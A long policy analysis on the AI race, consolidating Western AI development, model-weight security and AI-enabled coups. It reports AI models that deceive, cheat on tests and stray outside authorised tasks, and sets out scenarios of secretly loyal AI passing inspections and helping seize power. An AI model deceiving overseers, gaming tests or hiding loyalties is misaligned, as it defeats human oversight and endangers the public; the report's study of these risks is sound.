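On 12 September 2026, leaders of four competing developers called for slower progress or endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m., Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause but had not joined later industry-wide appeals. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

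Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He called current models a "gold mine of insight" and thought that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

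His plan had three steps. Anthropic would admit embedded assessors whether or not anyone else did. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would need government help because of antitrust law. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. So Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch it, but did not promise to slow down alone. One would expect the same choice from a company that believes it is in a race and from one that wants credit for caution while giving up little.

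David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies. Berkowitz suggests that, with Congress under pressure to act before the November elections, the companies may have wanted to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

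The appeals are therefore good evidence that the companies' leaders saw a problem with the race, or at least wanted people to think so. They do little to show that any of the leaders would give up much to fix it. Altman did say that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could be a real sacrifice, though companies postpone going public for many reasons.

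### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has slowed down by itself at least twice. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported in July. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

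OpenAI did this while it was almost level with Anthropic, when the race model predicts the least caution. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the extra work contributed to that result, but the company seems to have stayed among the leading developers despite the delay.

OpenAI had self-interested reasons to wait. It had caused the year's worst incident, and politicians were watching. An agent that deceives its users and wanders outside its task is also a bad product, so waiting made commercial sense. A harder test of a developer's caution would be a model that customers loved and that only the developer could see was dangerous. The public would probably not learn about such a case unless an employee or an embedded assessor reported it.

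### Have developers raced to the top?

In a Forethought note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson list ways competition might improve safety. Companies could scrutinise one another's systems, or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. They could also build safer products, if customers want them and can tell which ones are safe.

All of these have happened to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both publish safety research. Customers can now use Gray Swan's tracker to compare how often agents cheat.

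Safety frameworks are the best example of one company's precaution spreading to others. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks then became a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators could require what the companies were already doing, which turned a voluntary practice into a legal minimum in some places. A single project could also have written a framework, but it would have been harder to show that the idea worked for more than one organisation.

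The frameworks have not become steadily stricter, however. Developers copied the practice of having one, but they later weakened the pledge to pause. Embedded assessors may be another precaution that spreads, since OpenAI quickly promised to follow Anthropic's example. But both companies made their promises after a serious incident and with legislation in prospect, so it is hard to credit competition.

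Under its policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's precaution if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it for no more effort or cost. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delaying a model to do this. This kind of race to the top could quickly spread improvements that need little extra effort or money, but it would do little to spread precautions that take months.

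There seems to be no independent study of whether a race to the top has occurred. A convincing example would be a developer accepting a long delay because a rival had adopted a costly safeguard, and none of the cases above fits.

### Would a single Western project calm the race with China?

If every Western developer merged, the combined project would have no Western rivals to race. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation might have curbed the race between separate companies anyway.

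They find the effect on China much harder to predict. They start with the size of America's lead. A country far ahead has less reason to hurry, as in the race model, and a single project might lengthen the lead by pooling the West's chips.

But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps faster and more efficiently. It might also try to hold America back, for example by blockading Taiwan, or try harder to steal model weights. And a government that had created its project to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop when the time came, so the lead might go unused. Hadshar and Davidson guess that a merger would probably intensify the race between the two countries.

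They say they could be wrong if China lacked the chips to keep up, or if the American merger went surprisingly smoothly. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* partly supports the first possibility, since it says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. But it also says Chinese developers' models are not far behind in quality, so a shortage of chips has not yet stopped them from competing.

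The same lead limits how far American companies can slow down while they remain separate. Amodei wrote that if they slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed "will pull ahead". The average gap that Epoch AI measured would allow about seven months, and probably less, because the gap would shrink as American companies slowed down. A merger would not remove this limit, but it might extend it if the pooled chips increased the lead.

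### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Supporters of a national race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with the following payoffs. The first number in each cell is America's and the second is China's.

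| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. America should therefore race whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China.

These payoffs make sense only if AGI is feasible soon and whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. It must also matter greatly to a country's security who controls AGI first, and the other side must be racing or likely to start.

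Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. An AI that escaped human control would also harm the country that built it. A country that feared losing the race might start a war to prevent its rival from winning. Even if the AI followed instructions, a small group might use it to seize power. Rapid change could also weaken societies through a series of smaller shocks, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lost control without any single disaster. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a reader who dismisses one still has to address the others.

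Suppose that these dangers reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

America now does better to hold back if it expects China to hold back, and to race only if it expects China to race. Each side therefore needs to know what the other intends, which makes inspections and early talks far more valuable than they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a country might have to race against a rival that was certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that each country can influence the other through cooperation or carefully designed deterrence. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would necessarily be able to dominate the rest.

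Their opponents have a serious reply, which is that scientists may have to build very capable systems to learn how to align them, in which case slower progress in AI would mean slower progress in alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument fairly. Amodei would answer that existing models already offer more to learn than researchers have had time to study.

Much therefore depends on whether China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that China did not yet appear determined to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They worry that America, fearing a race, could provoke one. AI capabilities are harder to assess than missile numbers, so each government may misjudge the other's strength. Even an unfounded fear of being overtaken could make leaders quick to attack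 in a crisis.

American politicians have already done much to suggest that an AI race is under way. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese leaders would have reason to see a single national project as confirmation of this race, whatever its founders said about safety.

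## Is one project easier to secure than many?

A single Western project would gain little from leading the race if Chinese spies could copy its best model. Researchers at Forethought think that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but that thieves would also make more effort to steal them. The researchers can't tell which effect is larger.

### What a developer has to protect

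Model weights are the most obvious target. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its study of security at frontier developers on them because they result from everything that went into training. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost, needs only enough computing power to run the model, and can use it without restrictions or monitoring. But a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which gives the developer some chance to notice or block the copying.

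Research methods are harder to guard. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information their own work requires. Keeping methods from the most capable states could also require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

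A developer also has to protect its training from tampering, because someone could plant a secret loyalty in a model without stealing anything. RAND's study mentions this danger but does not cover it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from government and frontier developers, and sorted attackers into five classes, each with a corresponding security level. A developer at a given level can probably keep out attackers of that class and all weaker ones.

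| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
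| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals could do than about what states could do. They generally saw insiders as a serious risk.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that no developer publicly states its security level. The speaker also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become less common. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups but not states that singled it out. This suggests that it was aiming for about SL3, but does not show whether it reached that level. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out detailed requirements for the top level, appeared only in 2026, so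 it is unlikely that any developer has reached SL5.

An overseer cannot compare developers' security from public information. Publishing every weakness would help thieves, but a regulator could test each developer's defences confidentially.

### How much safer would one target be?

Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen, and the thefts are independent. As with unsafe releases, the chance of at least one theft is then 41%, so a single project is safer if its own chance of theft is below that.

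But thieves who would have attacked five companies may all attack the one that remains. If five teams of thieves make one attempt each, with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% whether they attack five companies or one. Merging then helps only if it discourages some of the thieves or makes each attempt harder. If better defences cut the chance per attempt to 5%, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds would fall to 23%. With ten attempts, it would be 40%.

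Hadshar and Davidson add that a single project might attract serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. Suppose strong defences take three years to build, and until then a project under serious attack has a 15% chance of theft each year. The chance of a theft before the defences are ready is 39% if the attacks begin at once, but 15% if they begin only in the third year.

The 41% figure also counts one theft the same as five. If each of the five companies held a different fifth of the valuable secrets, a thief who robbed one would get only that fifth, while a thief who robbed a merged project would get everything. If all five instead had nearly the same model, one stolen copy would do almost as much damage as five.

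Let D be the damage from the first theft as a share of the damage from losing everything, and suppose that each later theft adds an equal part of the rest. With five developers at 10% each, the expected number of thefts is 0.5. First thefts account for 0.41 of that and later thefts for 0.09, so the expected damage is

0.41 × D + 0.09 × (1 − D)/4

A single project does less expected damage only if its own chance of theft is below this number.

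| Damage from the first theft, as a share of losing everything | Chance of theft below which a single project is safer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 100% | 41% |

For model weights, the bottom rows look more realistic, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are nearly equal in capability. The higher rows may fit research methods better, because each company probably has some techniques that the others lack. A merged project might also build a more capable model than any of the companies could have built alone. If losing that model did twice as much damage, every figure in the right-hand column would halve.

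Developers that share suppliers also share weaknesses. Suppose that each of five developers has a 10% risk of theft, and half of that risk comes from one supplier whose failure would expose all five. Compared with five independent risks, the chance of at least one theft falls from 41% to 27.5%, because thefts are more likely to happen together. For the same reason, the chance of losing all five models rises from one in 100,000 to about 5%. Merging the developers would remove this danger only if the new project also stopped depending on the supplier.

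### Why sabotage is different from theft

A thief needs to succeed only once, so when developers' models are nearly equal, each additional developer gives thieves another chance to steal much the same capabilities. But additional developers can protect against sabotage. If saboteurs have an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of five developers' models, there is a 41% chance that at least one model is corrupt but only a one in 100,000 chance that all of them are. People who discovered a corrupt model would almost certainly have another they could use, including to help investigate the corrupt one. With a single project, there would be a 10% chance that the only frontier model was corrupt.

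Keeping developers separate protects less against sabotage if one corrupted model could do irreversible harm before anybody noticed. The protection also depends on how independent the developers are, since a saboteur who corrupted a shared supplier might reach them all. Still, protection against sabotage is one of the better security reasons for keeping developers separate, and an argument for merging that considers only theft leaves it out.

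### What grows with the number of projects, and what grows with their size

Hadshar and Davidson distinguish two kinds of exposure. One grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems that can fail. The other grows with total size, because every employee and building is a possible way in. A merged project much bigger than all the companies together could therefore be more exposed than they had been.

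If 5,000 insiders have access to important secrets, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of betraying them in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal is 39%. That chance is the same whether they work for one project or five, but an insider at one of five companies can usually betray only that company's secrets. Having separate companies already partly compartmentalizes the secrets, although staff carry knowledge between them. A merged project would have to create its own internal barriers to access, which would slow the sharing of ideas that was one reason for merging.

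A single project would have more money for security than any one company, and probably direct help from the government. Hadshar and Davidson argue that the government could instead protect several developers itself, or set strict standards that the companies would have a strong financial motive to meet. Research might also make good security cheaper. But Hadshar and Davidson say they are not security experts, and they list this among the main ways their case against consolidation could be wrong.

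A government may not have enough vetted specialists to protect five developers to the standard it could manage for one. Companies would also hesitate to restrict their researchers' travel and communication if a rival did not, though a legal requirement on all of them would remove that reason to hesitate. Government protection does not guarantee security, however. RAND includes several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

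Selling access to a model may affect security as much as the number of developers does. RAND points out that commercial models have to be available online almost all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A secret state project with no customers could disconnect its computers from the internet, but a private developer could do the same for a model it kept in-house. If a single project gave its weights to many companies to adapt and sell, as in one of the middle arrangements, it would lose much of its security advantage.

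Merging would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Hadshar and Davidson reason that better defences would keep most criminals and smaller states from stealing the weights, while China has the resources to keep trying and would have more reason to. A government worried mainly about terrorists obtaining a dangerous model therefore has a stronger security case for merging than one worried mainly about losing its lead.

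### What intruders have reached so far

In the best-known leaks of model weights, the developer had given copies to other people. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put it online. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model. RAND counts one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time. Having fewer developers would have meant fewer copies given out only if the remaining developers had been more careful about sharing.

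A hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of the breach from *The New York Times* more than a year later. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident* also reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed for leaking other information, thought the company's security was too weak to protect its core secrets from foreign intruders.

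In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information that had leaked from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. There is no sign that they copied the weights, and Anthropic found no evidence that they had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

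David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought the leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have gained access, but his only evidence was that amateurs had. A single project that let 40 companies use its model would have had much the same problem.

The intrusion at OpenAI that became public in September 2026 reached something more valuable, the private repository of code behind OpenAI's AI systems. Three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security start-up, began it on 23 July, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). They reported the weaknesses and stopped without examining the source code, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Sources told *The Wall Street Journal* that the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic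 secrets", as quoted in Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026). It reportedly did not hold model weights, according to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese account of the *Journal*'s report. After this and the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work.

CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that the researchers needed less than 72 hours. The small team and short time put the operation near the bottom of RAND's scale, but RAND drew up the scale in 2024, and three people with a 2026 AI model can do work that once took a much larger team. The researchers' first attempt, with an older Claude model, failed. They succeeded the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. A developer's defences can therefore become inadequate as soon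 as a rival releases a better model. This is a disadvantage of having several developers. Merging the American ones would reduce it, although Chinese developers would go on releasing models that help attackers.

OpenAI learned of this weakness because it invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays them for what they find. A classified project could hire testers with security clearances, but outsiders who probed it without permission would risk prison.

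In another attack in 2026, criminals tampered with widely used software packages, which let them compromise two OpenAI employees' devices and reach some internal code. OpenAI found no evidence that they had obtained its core intellectual property, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*.

None of these cases involved a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's private weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-equipped states. Such intruders often go undetected for years.

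### Copying a model without breaking in

Thieves can benefit from a model without stealing its weights. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Anthropic had said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 30 September, OpenAI published a report on its *Security* page about a coordinated distillation campaign it had disrupted.

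Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. People disagree about how much it has helped China. An American official told Reuters in November that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

Strong defences around the weights do little to stop distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. Any project that sells access is exposed, whether or not it has rivals. A merged project would have the advantage of seeing all the suspicious traffic in one place, whereas a campaign spread over several companies might look small to each. But separate companies could get most of that benefit by telling one another about suspicious accounts.

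### The spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project was a single national project with military security. The army fenced off the laboratory at Los Alamos, censored its staff's letters and kept its purpose secret. Two physicists there still gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, and neither knew the other was spying.

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain and come to America with a group of British scientists. American officials relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb, and the first bomb they tested, in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950. Theodore Hall was 19 when he first contacted Soviet agents in late 1944. American codebreakers later found evidence against him, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned what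 he had done only in the 1990s.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to let scientists there discuss their work more freely. This helped them solve hard problems, but it also let spies learn more. An AI project that depended on researchers sharing ideas would face the same tradeoff.

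Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb. Soviet scientists still had to find uranium and build reactors, just as someone who stole AI research methods would still need chips and time to train a model. Stolen weights would save a thief much more, but a spy cannot memorise them as Klaus Fuchs could memorise a bomb design. The Manhattan Project is therefore a better guide to the theft of research methods than of weights. It also cannot show whether several competing bomb projects would have leaked more.

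Hall later explained that he had feared what America might do if it alone had the bomb. A single AGI project could lead some of its staff to a similar fear, which would give them a reason to help another country catch up.

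## Who could hold a single project to account?

Theodore Hall feared what a country might do if it had no rival. The main objection to a single AI project is a similar fear, that the people in charge might use its systems to take over their own country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how this could happen. It considers future AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

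### Why a coup would need fewer people

Anyone who seizes power today needs many people's help. Soldiers have to follow illegal orders, officials have to keep the government running, and enough people have to go on working, and any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI could replace soldiers, officials and workers, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

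Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The most visible is AI that is openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders. In a crisis, the government might deploy the robots without deciding whether they should obey illegal orders.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. At present it would be hard to build one into a major model without colleagues noticing, because the work takes many skilled people. But a chief executive whose researchers were mostly AI systems could order them to build one in. The new model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those that design military systems. By the time a military inspected what it was buying, the AI might be able to take deliberate steps to pass the inspection.

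The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. A few people whose AI was far better at hacking and planning than anyone else's could take control of other people's military robots or secretly build their own.

Davidson and colleagues combine all three in a fictional scenario set in 2030. The US government merges frontier development into "Project Prometheus" and gives its director broad authority. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them make every later system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers can't detect the loyalty because the project's AI is much better than theirs. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has combat robots surround the White House.

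### What rivals would change

Competition makes the most difference by limiting a developer's exclusive access to the best AI. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself, but a company with close competitors has to sell its best models fairly soon or lose customers, so other people get AI nearly as good as its own. Even competing companies, though, use models internally for months before release, and they may never sell the most dangerous capabilities. Competition also doesn't stop a chief executive from demanding unmonitored access to an unreleased model.

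Rivals could help look for secret loyalties, since they would have the expertise and AI strong enough that it might find them. But sending prompts to a finished model, as rivals have done so far, is unlikely to be enough. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the training data and the inside of the model, and companies would be reluctant to show these to a competitor.

Rivals may be more useful as alternative suppliers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that militaries develop their systems with AI from several independent projects. Suppose a military buys equal shares of its robots from five developers, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of supplying robots with a secret loyalty. The table compares this with buying all the robots from one developer with the same 10% chance.

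| Share of the robots that a plotter needs | Chance that enough are disloyal: one supplier | Chance that enough are disloyal: five suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 10% | 41% |
| Two-fifths | 10% | 8.1% |
| Three-fifths | 10% | 0.9% |

Buying from several suppliers is therefore safer only if a plotter needs robots from more than one of them. A few battalions have been enough for some past coups, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A military that splits its orders would also have to make sure the loyal robots could and would resist the others. The lower rows probably overstate the danger from five suppliers, since two corrupt suppliers might well be loyal to different people. But if the developers had all used the same corrupted model to write their code, the military would in effect have one supplier.

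Having several developers helps least against AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. A president could demand obedient systems from every developer and would need only one to agree, much as the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms. Still, a government cannot change a private supplier's terms of service by itself, whereas if it owned the only project, it would be both supplier and customer and could set the terms alone.

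### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger

In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson treat power as the deciding issue. They expect a merger to concentrate power by removing competitors and giving everyone else worse access to advanced AI. It would also bring the project closer to the government, because a president can become much more involved in one project than in five. The project would gain government resources, and the project and the government would each become less able to check the other.

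They are very uncertain about their verdict that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but they think that anyone who is very confident in its benefits is mistaken. Besides their doubts about security and racing, they list four ways in which they could be wrong:

- Somebody might design a single project that reliably shared its AI and resisted coups. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing plan.
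- AI takeover, or the spread of technology that could end the world, might be a much greater danger than concentrated power.
- A very good single project might become politically achievable, or the achievable versions of plurality might all be bad.
- A merger might be inevitable.

Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and many researchers would put it higher. But a higher estimate favours a merger only if merging would make misalignment less likely to cause a disaster. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would, because they expect the race with China to intensify. Someone who disagrees with them about both China and misalignment has good reason to favour a merger.

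They argue that a single project isn't inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue equally and both make money. Competition law also discourages monopolies.

### The case for a public project

Supporters of a public project can reply that power over AI is already concentrated among people nobody elected. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. These companies' leaders decide what to build and whom to sell it to. Even a company's own board may be unable to restrain its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

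Davidson and colleagues make some of the best arguments for this side. They note that frontier AI has features of a natural monopoly, because training costs a great deal and each extra customer costs little. If so, the choice may eventually be between a private monopoly and a public one. In another of their scenarios, a company automates all its work and builds a vast industrial base. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the company's robots make thousands of small drones and takes over the country. A government that had nationalised the company earlier might have prevented this.

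A public project would face controls that a company can largely avoid. Voters can remove a president, courts can order officials to stop, and a legislature can cut off its funding. It would also have no shareholders pressing it to release a dangerous product.

A single project would also be simpler to inspect. An inspectorate with 100 specialists could assign them all to one organisation instead of 20 to each of five. They would have one set of computer systems to learn and one schedule of training runs to follow. If something went wrong, the project's director could not blame a competitor for setting the pace.

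These are serious arguments, and the one about inspection is probably right if the inspectors are independent of the people they inspect. But a government that owned the project would usually employ both. It would also already have an army and a police force, which a chief executive would have to build or capture. A public project is easier to hold to account only while voters, judges and legislators can find out what it is doing and can still stop it.

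### One agency as promoter and regulator

The US Atomic Energy Commission is a useful test of whether a government can oversee technology it develops itself. A 1954 law required the commission to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and regulate that industry's safety, while still making nuclear weapons. In 1961 it separated its regulatory staff from the rest of the agency, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later replaced it as regulator, a growing number of critics during the 1960s said its rules were too lax on issues such as radiation and reactor safety.

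The AEC spent far more on developing civilian reactors than on regulating them. Figures in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) show that regulation received $9 million in 1969, or 3.8% of the AEC's combined spending on the two, and $54 million in 1974, or 14%. Over the same period, the number of nuclear plants operating, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 247. The regulators had a single laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while all the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion. Development staff managed the research into reactor safety.

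The AEC could still criticise itself. One of its internal studies found that the safeguards on bomb-grade material in private hands were "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft. The study partly blamed the regulatory division, which had given safeguards less attention than reactor safety. But the people in the agency who could see the problem depended on commissioners whose main job was development.

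Congress abolished the AEC in a law that President Ford signed on 11 October 1974. By then both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the agency's regulatory and development roles. On 19 January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation and another new agency took over development (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The administration's bill would have kept the AEC's regulatory division intact under a new name. The Senate committee went further and gave the new regulator its own research staff, so that it would not have to rely on the developers for evidence.

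This supports the case for a public project in one respect, because elected politicians did break up a powerful agency. But it took them 20 years, and they had advantages that overseers of a secret AI project would lack. Private companies owned most of the reactors and applied for licences in public. Scientists and campaigners outside the government could study the plans and testify against them.

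The weapons plants were much closer to a secret state project, and Congress left them out of the reform. The new regulator could not license them, and the agency that ran them would check their safety itself, through an assistant administrator who reported to its head. In 1988 Congress created an independent safety board for these plants, but the board could only make recommendations. The next year FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor running it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

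The AEC's history is therefore mainly an argument against letting builders check their own work. A government could avoid that mistake with a single AI project if it set up a separate regulator with its own researchers and computers. The regulator would have to oversee secret and military work too, which the American reform left out.

### A second weapons laboratory

In 1952 the American government created competition within its own weapons programme by founding a second laboratory, at Livermore in California, to compete with Los Alamos. It did so partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Another purpose was to reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The government told Livermore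 to pursue different designs from those of Los Alamos.

Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954. By 1955 its designs were beginning to succeed, and the two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. They produced warheads small enough for submarine missiles and explosives that were less likely to go off by accident. These are mostly design achievements, and they would matter little to someone who wanted fewer or less powerful weapons.

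The best-known error that one laboratory caught in the other's work concerned an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that Livermore was developing in the 1980s to shoot down missiles. Teller sent the White House optimistic reports about it. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons work, wrote a letter to correct them, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. Los Alamos scientists later showed that the concept was not feasible. They had the knowledge to judge the laser and no stake in its success, and Livermore's director could not stop them from reporting what they found. No frontier AI developer has yet provided such a useful check on a rival's work.

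During the Cold War, such reviews between laboratories were informal and happened mostly after a failed test. The laboratories could test a bomb by exploding it, and America carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Reviews became more important when testing stopped, because calculations were then the main evidence that the weapons still worked. The National Academies committee found that the later reviews had increased confidence in the weapons, improved understanding of how they age and identified cheaper ways to prolong their lives. AI developers are in a similar position with the most dangerous failures, because nobody can safely cause one as a test.

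The rivalry meant the government had to pay for two sets of designers, and prototypes were so expensive that it did not build one for every competition. In the 2000s it had the laboratories compete to design a replacement warhead but gave their experts no chance to criticise each other's ideas before the final presentations. The contest produced innovative designs but also what the National Academies committee called "deep resentments". Competition alone did not lead to useful criticism, which the government had to arrange separately.

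Washington Monthly describes the case for merging the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, which would probably have meant closing Livermore. A merger would have saved money and left fewer places with nuclear material to guard. But the magazine also quotes someone who would ask people at Livermore what was wrong with a machine at Los Alamos. An overseer would lose that source of information in a merger.

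### Is duplication worth paying for?

Martin Landau, an American political scientist, defended this kind of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other controls. Landau thought governments should likewise have some agencies able to do one another's work, because reformers who removed every overlap to save money would leave nothing to fall back on.

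His argument relies on how seldom independent units all fail at once. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) applies this to a process of 100 steps that each work 99% of the time. The whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time, but an independent backup for every step would raise that to about 99%.

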